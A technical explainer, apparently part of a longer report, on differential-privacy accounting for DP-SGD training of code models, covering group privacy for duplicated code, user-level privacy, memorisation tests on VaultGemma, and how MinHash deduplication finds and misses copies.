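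That last conversion still loses precision, because a limit on moments gives only an upper limit on the tail of a distribution. Newer accountants keep the distribution itself. They divide the range of possible losses into narrow bins, store the probability of each bin, and combine the steps with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for finding the distribution of a sum. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) made this practical for long training runs. Its algorithm shifts the bins slightly to keep the average loss correct, which makes most of the rounding errors cancel. It needs time roughly proportional to √T for T identical steps, and returns both an upper and a lower limit on the true ε. In the paper's test with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, the two limits nearly coincided, and the Rényi accountant overestimated ε significantly.

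Gopi and colleagues note that lowering the calculated ε from 2 to 1 through more precise accounting can let a developer train four times as long within the same privacy budget.

Google's open-source dp_accounting library includes an accountant of this kind, which Ganesh (2024) summarises in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*. The accountant starts from two one-dimensional distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs from any pair of neighbouring datasets. For a step of DP-SGD, these are N(0, σ²) and the mixture (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²). The accountant computes the distribution of the privacy loss, combines T copies of it, and finds the smallest ε that satisfies the chosen δ. It does this for both adding a record and removing one, and the final ε must satisfy δ in both cases.

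Apart from small rounding errors, the result cannot be improved if the attacker sees the weights after every step. Ganesh proves this with an artificial training problem that reaches the limit exactly. A company that publishes only its final model reveals less, but Ganesh conjectures that for losses like those of neural networks, this lowers the true ε only marginally or not at all. Existing proofs of a real improvement need further assumptions, such as a loss function with a single valley, which a transformer does not have.

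### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a vulnerability detector on 50,000 functions. Its batches average 500 functions, so q = 1/100, and it trains for 2,000 steps, or twenty passes through the data. It sets σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, which is well below 1/50,000. Ganesh uses the same settings for an image classifier.

The crudest calculation adds up the steps. For any μ, a procedure that satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy has

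δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For a record in the batch, one step has μ = 1/σ = 1, and the formula gives ε ≈ 5.5 at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling reduces ε to about 1.22 at δ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two thousand such steps add up to ε ≈ 2,440 at δ = 0.000001. Advanced composition gives a larger total because a per-step ε of 1.22 is too big for it to help.

For the same run, the moments accountant gives its lowest ε at λ = 6. The log moment is 0.00428 per step, or 8.56 for the whole run. Adding log(1/δ), which is 13.82, and dividing by 6 gives ε ≈ 3.7.

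Bu and colleagues offer a shortcut based on the tendency of long runs to approach the Gaussian curve. The whole run approximately satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy with

μ ≈ q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Here, that is 0.01 × √(2,000 × 1.718), or about 0.59. The conversion formula then gives ε ≈ 2.7.

| Calculation for the same training run | ε at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|
| Adding up the steps | about 2,440 |
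| Moments accountant | 3.7 |
| Central-limit formula | 2.7 |

The central-limit formula approximates the ε that an exact accountant would compute. Gopi and colleagues showed that it can significantly underestimate this value, which overstates the privacy protection. Bu and colleagues had earlier presented the formula's smaller ε as a stronger guarantee and suggested using the difference to reduce the noise. For a classifier of handwritten digits with μ = 0.57, they obtained ε = 2.32, compared with 3.01 from the moments accountant. For the vulnerability detector, the exact ε probably lies between 2.7 and 3.7. The formula is good for planning, but a developer should publish the upper limit from a numerical accountant.

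With μ = 0.59, an attacker's AUC is at most Φ(0.59/√2), or about 0.66. Membership advantage is at most about 0.23, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% an attacker can identify at most about 0.6% of members. Knowing only that ε = 2.7 would give a looser AUC bound of 0.94.

Most of this protection comes from keeping the batches secret. Each function is in the batch for about 20 of the 2,000 steps. The μ values of Gaussian steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If an attacker knew which 20 steps used the function, μ would be √20, or about 4.5, which is almost no privacy.

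The developer can trade privacy for more training steps or less noise. Doubling the number of steps raises μ by a factor of 1.4, to 0.83. Doubling the noise multiplier to 2 instead lowers μ to 0.24. Halving the multiplier to 0.5 raises μ to 3.3 because of the exponential inside the square root, so reducing the noise weakens the privacy guarantee sharply once σ falls below 1.

The formula breaks down for very small σ. Grigorenko and colleagues used σ = 0.2746 and batches of 512 for a single pass through 80,000 records, or about 156 steps. The formula gives a μ of about 61 for these values, but their stated ε of 30 corresponds to a μ of about 4.7 at δ = 0.00001. The Gaussian curve doesn't fit because the run has too few steps and far too little noise.

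### What LoRA changes

Both groups fine-tuned their code models with LoRA, which trains two thin matrices in place of each large one. Grigorenko and colleagues give an explanation common in the field, that LoRA makes the gradients smaller, so "less noise must be added" to reach a given ε.

The noise multiplier needed for a given ε does not depend on the number of trainable weights, because the accountant's only inputs are the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and δ. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a method for generating images privately, includes a theorem that full fine-tuning and LoRA have the same (ε, δ) guarantee when they use the same q, σ, T and clipping norm C. Each trainable weight also receives noise with the same standard deviation, σC.

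LoRA reduces the number of weights that receive noise, and the length of a random noise vector grows with the square root of its number of coordinates. Suppose a model has one trainable matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and uses the JetBrains settings, where σC is about 0.137. The noise is about 562 long in full fine-tuning, which trains all 16.8 million weights, and about 35 long with a rank-8 LoRA, which trains 65,536. The sum of 512 gradients, each clipped to a length of 0.5, is at most 256 long, which happens when they all point the same way. The noise is therefore more than twice as long as the strongest possible signal in full fine-tuning and about a seventh as long with LoRA.

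This makes it plausible that LoRA produces better models at the same ε. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies DP-SGD to medical chatbots, also credits LoRA with saving memory, which allows larger batches, and with making training more stable. But the number of weights alone can't show whether LoRA produces better models. Abadi and colleagues expected that a wider network might suffer more from the noise, but found that its accuracy did not fall. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

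*PRISM* (2026) describes two difficulties that LoRA introduces. First, doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves the product BA unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But the gradients for A and B change, and clipping may then shorten them by a different amount. Second, the program adds noise to both matrices. When the model multiplies them, the noise in B also multiplies the noise in A, which produces an additional error that full fine-tuning does not have. Both difficulties can reduce LoRA's benefit to the model's quality, but neither weakens the privacy guarantee.

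LoRA does not always leave the true ε unchanged. In *LoRA and Privacy*, Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026) studied a variant in which A is random and stays fixed while only B learns. The fixed matrix acts as a random filter on the gradient. They prove that, when the program also adds noise, this filter can make the true ε smaller than the noise alone would imply. Standard accountants ignore this effect, so the ε they report remains valid but may be higher than the true value.

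The filter cannot replace the noise. Hu and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of an attack on image classifiers trained with LoRA and no added noise. Their attacker could choose the record to be tested and knew all the other training records. The attack's AUC was above 0.99 at every LoRA rank they tried, from 16 to 512.

### What the calculation takes as given

An accountant computes ε from a few numbers, without access to the training program, so the result is correct only if the following conditions hold.

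1. *The program samples records independently.* At every step, each record must have its own chance q of entering the batch, and the attacker must not learn which batches it entered. Many programs shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into batches instead, which needs a different analysis. Even Abadi and colleagues did this in practice, while assuming independent sampling in the proof. Drawing a random batch of fixed size changes the result too. Ganesh finds that it needs about twice the noise multiplier for nearly the same ε.

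2. *The program clips every record's gradient.* It must clip each one separately, before adding them up, and the limit C must cover all the trainable weights together, unless the accountant allows for separate limits. To save memory, a program may process a large batch in several small parts. This is safe if it still clips each record's gradient and adds the full noise to the total. Clipping the average of each part would not limit the influence of a single record.

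3. *One record contains everything that the guarantee should protect.* Catal and colleagues aimed to protect each individual code snippet, and split their files into windows of up to 1,024 tokens with a stride setting of 256. If consecutive windows overlap, one line of code can belong to more than one record, and the stated ε does not cover all of that line's influence. The same is true of a function that appears in the corpus k times.

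4. *The dataset is fixed before training.* The proof compares two runs whose data differ in one record. If the developer first filters the corpus by comparing records with one another, as deduplication does, then adding one file can change which other files remain, and the two training sets may differ in more than one record.

5. *The developer does not use the data in any way that the accountant leaves out.* Grigorenko and colleagues searched over five LoRA ranks and four privacy budgets before settling on one combination. If a developer compares several models trained on private data and publishes the best, the choice itself can reveal something about the data, even if each run has its own guarantee. Abadi and colleagues note that the costs of all the trial runs can simply be added up, and that better methods exist. Their suggestion to set C to the median gradient length also uses the data,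 unless the developer measures the median on public code. They fixed the number of steps and the privacy settings in advance, because adjusting them in response to intermediate results can invalidate an ordinary accountant's total.

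## What the proof still covers when code is repeated

The theorem behind DP-SGD still holds when code is copied. For the company with the same date-parsing function in forty files, the stated ε still limits how much each file can affect the model. But it does not limit how well an attacker can tell whether the company trained on the function at all, because the stated ε applies to corpora that differ in one record, and a corpus with forty copies differs from a corpus with none in forty.

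### Group privacy

A weaker guarantee does apply, and it follows from using the definition repeatedly. Let D₀ be the corpus with all k copies, D₁ the corpus with one copy removed, and so on down to Dₖ, which has none. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next. Write Pⱼ for the probability that training on Dⱼ produces a model in some set S. Then

P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

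P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

After k such steps, the factor in front of Pₖ is e^(kε), and δ is multiplied by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). This sum has k terms, each smaller than e^(kε). A procedure that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record is therefore (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-differentially private for any k records changed together, a property called *group privacy*.

The guarantee weakens very quickly as copies are added. If ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for a single copy, ten copies give ε = 10 and, by the simpler formula, δ ≈ 0.22. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the exact sum, which lowers δ to about 0.013. This hardly helps, because ε = 10 alone allows a membership advantage above 0.999. With twelve copies, the simpler formula gives a δ above 1, so the inequality no longer rules anything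 out.

Group privacy holds for any k records, whether or not they are alike, so a developer can use the theorem without deciding how similar two functions must be to count as copies. The developer still needs to know k, and no privacy accountant measures how often a corpus repeats a function.

### A tighter calculation for DP-SGD

The general rule applies to any private procedure, so it does not use anything specific to DP-SGD. Ganesh worked out the exact group guarantee for DP-SGD with independent sampling. Each of the k copies enters each batch with probability q, independently of the others, so the number of copies in a batch follows a binomial distribution with parameters k and q. For forty copies and q = 1/100, about 67% of batches contain no copy, 27% contain one, and 6% contain two or more.

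Each copy contributes a clipped gradient of length at most C, so j copies can shift the sum by at most jC. The accountant therefore compares N(0, σ²) with N(X, σ²), where X follows the binomial distribution. It then combines T steps as it does for a single record.

The shift reaches jC only if all j gradients have length C and point in the same direction. Exact copies have the same gradient at any given step, so forty copies of a file come much closer to this worst case than forty unrelated files would.

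Ganesh compared this calculation with the general rule for T = 2,000, q = 1/100 and δ = 0.000001, the settings used for the vulnerability detector in the example above. The tight ε grew almost in proportion to the number of records, even when it had reached about 50. The ε from the general rule grew exponentially.

The general rule also caused a numerical failure. To obtain δ = 0.000001 for a group of k records, the software must first find ε for one record at a δ that is smaller by a factor of k·e^(kε). For nine records and a single-record ε of 3, that factor is about five trillion. With σ = 1, the function in TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for private training, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. Ganesh's method gave a finite value for nine records, close to nine times the ε for one. The infinite value came from the limits of computer arithmetic and did not mean that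 the training run had lost all privacy at nine copies.

*Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) and *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) also analyse sampling and groups together instead of applying the general rule afterwards.

Even the best accounting leaves little protection for code with many copies. The detector's training run had μ ≈ 0.59 for one function. Dong and colleagues prove that a procedure with μ-Gaussian differential privacy has kμ-Gaussian differential privacy for groups of k, and that this bound cannot be improved in general. Ten copies of a function therefore give μ ≈ 5.9.

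| Copies of the function | μ | AUC limit | Advantage limit | TPR limit at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 10 | 5.90 | above 0.9999 | 0.997 | 99.8% |

These figures are approximate because the 0.59 came from the central-limit formula. Ten copies raise ε at δ = 0.000001 from about 2.7 to about 45. The figures are also upper limits, so an attacker might do much worse against a real model, but the company can no longer expect that on the basis of the proof.

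### Records that are related but not copied

One record can also give information about another without being a copy of it. Humphries and colleagues studied this with a different membership game. The model's owner randomly picks one of several data sources, such as hospitals, and draws all n training records from it. A coin flip then decides whether the attacker receives one of these records or a record from a different source. The attacker knows what each source's data look like but not which source the owner chose, so without the model the attacker can only guess whether the record was used for training.

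The usual limit on membership advantage fails in this game, and the failure comes from one step in its proof. To find the probability of a given model, the proof averages over all the possible sets of n − 1 other training records. If records are independent, this average is the same whether or not the tested record z was a member, because

Pr(other records | z) = Pr(other records).

The two cases then differ only in z, so their probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε. In the hospital game, the other training records come from z's hospital if z is a member and from another hospital if it is not. The two averages therefore cover entirely different datasets, and the e^ε bound does not apply because it covers a change in only one record.

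In the extreme case, each source can produce only one record, and the training set is n copies of that record. Changing the source changes all n records, so the proof has to apply the definition n times, and the limit becomes e^(nε). For 10,000 records and an ε of only 0.01, the limit is e^100.

Humphries and colleagues then measured how much dependence helps real attacks. They trained small neural networks with differential privacy on tables of personal data and ran existing attacks without adapting them to exploit the dependence. Most of these attacks flag records with a low loss as members. For comparison, they pooled the members and non-members of each experiment, split them again at random, and repeated the training and attacks.

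The advantage was highest with an artificial split, in which a clustering algorithm divided US census records into two dissimilar groups. The researchers trained on 10,000 records from one group and used 10,000 from the other as non-members. At ε = 1 and above, the advantage was close to 1, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. With 2,000 members from a dataset about reoffending, the advantage was almost exactly 1 at ε = 10.

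More natural splits had varied effects:

- *Hospital regions.* Training on 10,000 records from one Texas health region, with other regions as non-members, raised the advantage only modestly.
- *Separate hospitals.* In a small heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, training on one hospital raised it substantially. But the attack slightly exceeded the theoretical limit even on the randomly mixed data. The researchers attribute this to the small datasets, from which they drew records without replacement.
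- *Data preparation.* Two research groups had each prepared a dataset from the 1994 US census. Training on one and using the other as non-members gave a much higher advantage than random mixing, and DP-SGD did little to reduce it.
- *Gender balance.* A model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 leaked about as much as a model trained without privacy on equal numbers of women and men. When at least three-quarters of the training records came from men, the attack sometimes did worse than guessing.

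Humphries and colleagues stress that none of this is a flaw in differential privacy. The training procedures met the definition, but the definition does not limit what an attacker can learn in this game.

Defenders of differential privacy would add that much of what these attacks detect is a property of a population. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by privacy experts to a paper on the US census, states this position in its title. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* argues against judging privacy by everything an attacker learns from a data release, because this would count gaining general knowledge as a violation.

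The results on gender support this reply. The attack did badly on models trained mostly on men because women's records were easier to classify, even for a model trained only on men. The attack was measuring how easy a record was to classify, and members happened to be easier to classify than non-members in some experiments and harder in others. The hospital game also never tests a patient from the chosen hospital whose record the owner left out. An attacker who identifies the hospital can therefore win every round without being able to tell which of its patients were in the training set.

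The reply is less convincing when all forty copies of a function belong to one company, because the company may want to hide what its files have in common. Humphries and colleagues also removed duplicate rows from their data, so their experiments show the effect of similar records but not of exact copies.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee leaves out

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) provides more direct evidence on repetition. It describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD on web pages, code and scientific articles. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

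Google formed these sequences in two steps that could spread a document over several records. It first sampled documents from better sources more often, so one document could appear up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. It then packed the text into sequences, splitting long documents and combining short ones. The report states that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units.

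For a sequence that appears seven times, the general rule for groups gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009, which allows an advantage of nearly 1. A document of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, so seven samples of it could produce about thirty-five records. These calculations include only the repetition that Google introduced. Any copies of the document on other websites would add to the total.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but will in general be able to provide one that occurs in many. They add that user-level protection would be a better choice when a developer knows which data belong to which user.

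To test for memorisation, Google also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The model never did, even approximately, while all the earlier Gemma models, which Google trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of their training text.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test on text more likely to be memorised. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, an open text collection, and whose first half is always followed there by the same second half. VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6% of them. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on similar data without differential privacy, did so for 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of about VaultGemma's size, for 10.7%.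 With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. In one case it completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that it could hardly have guessed.

On frequently repeated text, VaultGemma reproduced only about 30% less than the comparable models. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often each passage appeared in it, and a model can complete some passages without having seen them. Even so, the result differs greatly from Google's, as one would expect from the guarantee.

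### Choosing a unit of privacy for code

The obvious remedy is to protect more than one sequence at a time. For code, a developer could choose from several units of privacy, but each leaves out some copies.

| Unit of privacy | What the guarantee compares | Copies it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token window or function | Training with and without one piece of a file | The rest of the file, overlapping windows and other copies of the function |
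| File | Training with and without one file | The same function pasted into another file |
| Repository | Training with and without one project | Forks of the project and code copied from it |
| Developer | Training with and without everything one person wrote | Copies that other people added to their own projects |
| Organisation | Training with and without all of one organisation's code | Copies at other organisations |

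If all forty copies of the date-parsing function are in one repository, a repository-level ε covers them together. If each copy is in a different repository, the company again has to use the guarantee for a group of forty.

Larger units need much more noise because there are fewer of them. Suppose the 50,000 functions in the detector's training set come from 200 repositories. With functions as the unit, batches average 500 records, and a noise multiplier of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.002C to each coordinate of the average gradient. With repositories as the unit and batches of 20, q rises from 1/100 to 1/10. The central-limit formula then gives a noise multiplier of about 7.6 to keep μ at 0.59 over 2,000 steps. This raises the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to 0.38C, 190 times as much.

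If a guarantee covers all of an organisation's code, and a company fine-tunes a model only on its own code, the neighbouring dataset is empty. A strong guarantee would then require the finished model to be almost indistinguishable from one that had never seen the company's code, so there would be no reason to train it. Organisation-level privacy makes sense only for a model trained on code from many organisations.

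### Training with a larger unit

Most research on units larger than a single record treats each person as the unit, which is called *user-level* differential privacy. The same methods work for repositories or organisations, as long as each record belongs to exactly one of them.

One method is to keep at most k records per user and then run ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect any group of k records. This is *example-level sampling*, because the program still draws individual records for each batch.

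The alternative is *user-level sampling*. At each step, the program draws a random set of users and averages the gradients of some of each user's records. It then clips each user's average to length C and adds noise to the sum of the clipped averages. Each user can shift that sum by at most C, whether they have one file or 5,000, so the ordinary accountant applies, with users in place of records.

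Ponomareva and colleagues note that capping the data requires no change to the training software. For user-level sampling, the developer has to carry each user's identity through the data pipeline, build batches by user, and change how the program clips gradients.

Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 240,000 Enron emails, with a privacy guarantee that covered all the emails from any one sender. The median sender had two emails, and the most active had 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

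| ε | Perplexity with capped data | Perplexity with user-level sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

User-level sampling was slightly better each time. Without privacy, the model reached a perplexity of 18.64, far lower than with either method, so protecting senders at all raised perplexity much more than choosing the less effective method did. On summaries of books, where each book was one unit, the two methods were again close, and capping was marginally better at ε = 8.

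The best cap on emails per sender depended on ε. With randomly chosen emails, five worked best at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. A higher cap provides more varied data but requires more noise. User-level sampling worked best when it drew random chunks from all of a user's text joined together. This would suit code, because a repository-level guarantee does not depend on where the files are cut.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) reports larger experiments with a model of 350 million parameters. They used Ganesh's accounting for groups, which removed much of the unnecessary noise that had made capping look worse in earlier work. On 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, user-level sampling was at least as good as capping in every setting. It helped most when ε was small or when the researchers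 had more computation available. The median number of records per user was a good cap.

On CC-News, a collection of news articles grouped by website, user-level sampling performed better in many but not all settings. The paper reports that it did especially well at small ε (strong privacy). However, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a later summary of the same work, lists strong privacy on CC-News as an exception where it did not. Both report that user-level sampling needs enough computation to perform better.

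The values of ε in these experiments are not valid guarantees for the trained models. Charles and colleagues calculated them as if the batches were sampled independently, but formed the batches by shuffling. For CC-News, they also assumed ten times as many websites as the data contained. They used the values only to compare methods.

Neither team trained on code repositories, and capping may compare better with user-level sampling on copied code than their results suggest. User-level sampling works well when the gradients from a user's records point in different directions. Their average is then shorter than the individual gradients, so the developer can choose a smaller C and add less noise. If the records are copies, the average is as long as each gradient and this benefit disappears. Charles and colleagues conjecture that capping needs no more noise than user-level sampling for copied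 records, provided that both methods use all of each user's records and the same sampling rate.

### Code with several owners

User-level methods usually assume that every record belongs to one person. A source file often has several authors, and a fork contains the work of everyone who contributed to the original project. If the fork were assigned only to the person who created it, the other contributors' guarantees would not cover their code in the fork.

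*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for data such as emails, which can contain secrets of both the sender and the recipients. It attributes each record to a set of people. Two datasets count as neighbours if they have the same attributions and differ only in the contents of records attributed to one person, all of which may change at once. A model trained on code with this guarantee would be nearly the same even if someone had replaced the text of every file that Alice helped write.

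Under this definition, the proof covers what the files contain but not who contributed to which file. A stronger definition would remove Alice and all her records from the dataset, but the researchers do not know how to meet it efficiently for language models. They consider attacks that exploit the difference between the two definitions quite unlikely on realistic data.

Clipping each user's average gradient no longer works when users share records. If Alice and Ben wrote a file together, changing it changes both of their averages, as *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via $b$-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) notes. Ganesh and colleagues instead choose a subset of the data in which nobody has more than k records, and use the privacy accounting for groups of k records.

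Choosing the largest such subset is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every dataset. The researchers instead went through the records from fewest owners to most, keeping each one unless one of its owners had already reached the cap. They tested this rule on abstracts of scientific papers, counting every author of a paper as an owner of its abstract. With a cap of two, the rule kept 370,019 of about 1.7 million abstracts. An exact solver kept only 1.3% more, so most of the loss came from the cap itself.

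The rule also favours papers with few authors. A model trained on a random subset of the same size did better than one trained on the rule's selection, an improvement equivalent to raising ε by a factor of at least 1.4. Applied to code, the rule would tend to keep files that one person wrote and discard widely shared ones.

For larger datasets, *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs on many machines in parallel. In each round, the algorithm selects candidate records for their owners and keeps a record only if none of its owners would exceed the cap.

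These guarantees still hold when data is repeated if the privacy accounting includes each repeat. Ganesh and colleagues got better models by adding some abstracts to the training set more than once, because more training data reduced the relative effect of the noise. Each repeat counted towards its authors' caps, so the guarantee still held.

All of these methods need a list of who owns each record. Version-control systems log who added a file to a repository, but that person may have pasted the code from somewhere else. If twelve developers each paste the same function into their own projects and the list names only them as owners, a developer-level guarantee treats the copies as twelve people's separate work. Removing any one developer leaves eleven copies in the training set, and the general rule for groups again multiplies ε by twelve.

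## How much code repeats, and what deduplicating first does to the guarantee

How much a guarantee protects depends on k, the number of copies, so a developer needs to know how large k gets in real code. Most developers of code models delete copies before training, which lowers k. But deleting copies requires reading the private data, and the privacy accountant for DP-SGD does not count what that step reveals.

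### Where copies come from

Developers *fork* a repository by copying all of it so they can change it independently. Many also *vendor* the libraries they use, which means storing a library's source inside their own repository, so one popular library can sit in thousands of projects. Code generators write many files from one template. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, a study for the software company GitLab, Chopra (2026) examined 306 randomly chosen public repositories and found that the largest group of near-copies consisted of machine-generated classes.

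Other copies cover only part of a file. Thousands of otherwise unrelated files open with the same licence text. Programmers also paste functions from their own older projects or from Stack Overflow.

Version control is another source of repetition, because Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps every past version of every file. Older training sets used only the latest version, but some newer ones include the history to teach models how programmers change code. A file edited thirty times can then appear thirty times, and each version may be about 95% identical to the one before.

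### Measurements of repeated code

*DéjàVu* (2017), by Lopes and colleagues, is the best-known early measurement of code duplication. According to *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), they analysed 428 million Python, Java and JavaScript files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found that 70% of the code was clones of existing files.

Datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies contained fewer duplicates. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, checked ten such datasets, counting two files as near-duplicates if the names and literal values in their code overlapped by roughly 70 to 80%. The share of surplus copies ranged from 4.7% in a small Java dataset to 68.7% in Concode, a set of Java methods. Concode treats each function as a separate record, and Allamanis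 suggests that the other datasets might have higher shares if split the same way. This matters for vulnerability detectors, which mostly work on functions.

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent count in *UltraData-Code*. They archived the latest version of public GitHub repositories and had 7.11 billion files after basic cleaning. They then removed about 472 million files that an earlier check had marked for deletion, followed by near-duplicates among the rest, which left 3.98 billion files, a 44% reduction overall.

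That percentage understates the repetition, because Tu and colleagues deliberately keep about half of each near-duplicate group. Their procedure removed about 2.66 billion near-duplicates, and since it removes at most half of any group, the groups contained at least 5.3 billion files. About 80% of the files they compared therefore had at least one near-copy. Large groups also stay large after deduplication, since a group of forty files shrinks only to twenty.

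Chopra found that the full history of a typical repository, counting every version of every file, is 19 times as large as the current code. In 25 mature projects, the median was 89 times. The next table shows how much remains after deduplication, again as a multiple of the current code.

| Repositories | Full history | After removing exact copies | Near-copies removed at 0.7 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
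| Random sample | 19 | 19 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Mature projects | 89 | 89 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

The last three columns give the similarity above which the program treats two files as copies. For the mature projects, those columns cover only the ten that Chopra could process in full.

### How large the families are

The group privacy guarantee depends on the size of each family of duplicates, which a percentage of duplicates does not give. Allamanis reports averages between 2.1 and 6.1 files per family, with a median of 2 in nine of the ten datasets and 3 in Concode. Averages in this range are possible even when some families are very large. If a corpus has 99 pairs of copies and one family of 200, the median family size is two and the average is about four, but about half of the duplicated files belong to the family of 200.

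The median source file has 7 versions in Chopra's random sample, 26 in the mature projects, and 139 in pytest, a Python testing tool. The vulnerability detector in the earlier example had μ ≈ 0.59 for one record. If a company trained it on seven nearly identical versions of a function, μ could reach 4.1, which allows a membership advantage of 0.96.

Chopra also traced 2,229 real bug fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix bugs in twelve Python projects. The lines a fix added reappeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed, and a mean of 40. For 64% of fixes, they reappeared in at least ten. Training a model on whole files from such a history would repeat most fixes so often that a typical guarantee for one record would provide almost no guaranteed protection for them.

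### How deduplication finds copies

Developers usually remove copies in two passes. *Granite Code Models* (2024), a report on a family of IBM models, describes both. The first pass finds exact copies with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value. Identical files always get the same value, and in practice any difference, even one extra space, produces a different one. The program keeps one file for each value.

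The second pass looks for near-copies. Take this function:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

If the program ignores punctuation, the function is a sequence of 16 words, and sliding a five-word window along it gives 12 overlapping pieces, called *shingles*. The first is "def parse_date text day month". The *Jaccard similarity* of two files is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles that appear in either. If a colleague copies the function and changes the slash to a hyphen, the hash changes but the similarity is still 1.

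Comparing every pair among billions of files would take far too long. MinHash avoids most of the work by numbering all the shingles at random and keeping only the lowest number in each file. The chance that two files have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 256 random numberings and estimates the similarity as the share of numberings in which the two files' lowest numbers match.

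A further trick, locality-sensitive hashing, cuts this list of numbers into bands and compares two files only if at least one whole band matches. With b bands of r numbers each, files with similarity J meet with probability

1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With 25 bands of ten numbers, the chance that two files match in at least one band is 2% at a similarity of 0.5, 51% at 0.7 and almost 100% at 0.9. The method therefore misses many pairs just above the threshold unless the developer uses more bands or puts fewer numbers in each.

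Many programs then link every matching pair and treat each linked set as one family. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same family, even if A and C have little in common. The program keeps one member of each family, though Tu and colleagues keep half.

*StarCoder* (2023), a report on an open code model, used five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7. Chopra writes that The Stack v2, a widely used open code corpus, kept those settings, and that OpenCoder, another open project, deduplicates file by file. Running The Stack v2's hashing on the current code of 31 repositories removed 15.6% of the bytes, much less than the 44% in UltraData-Code. But a few dozen selected projects share far less code than all of GitHub.

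### What slips through

Renaming a variable can hide a short copy. If the colleague renames `text` to `s` in the function above, only two words change, but seven of the twelve shingles contain at least one of them. The two versions then share 5 of 19 shingles, a similarity of 0.26.

Longer files tolerate more editing. When a fraction f of the shingles changes, the similarity falls to (1 − f)/(1 + f), so a copy drops below 0.7 once about 18% of its shingles differ. Each isolated change affects five shingles, so renaming roughly one word in every 28 is enough, and an ordinary refactoring can do that without changing how the program works.

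Pasted functions are a bigger gap in file-level deduplication. Suppose the date-parsing function makes up 5% of each of forty otherwise unrelated files. Any two of the files have a similarity of only about 0.03, so file-level deduplication keeps all forty. Deduplicating functions separately would find the exact copies, but a developer who wants to train a completion model on whole files would then have to remove parts of them. Chopra found that even after file-level deduplication, the median repository had 4.5% of its source code in passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in its other files. Copies in other repositories would add to this.

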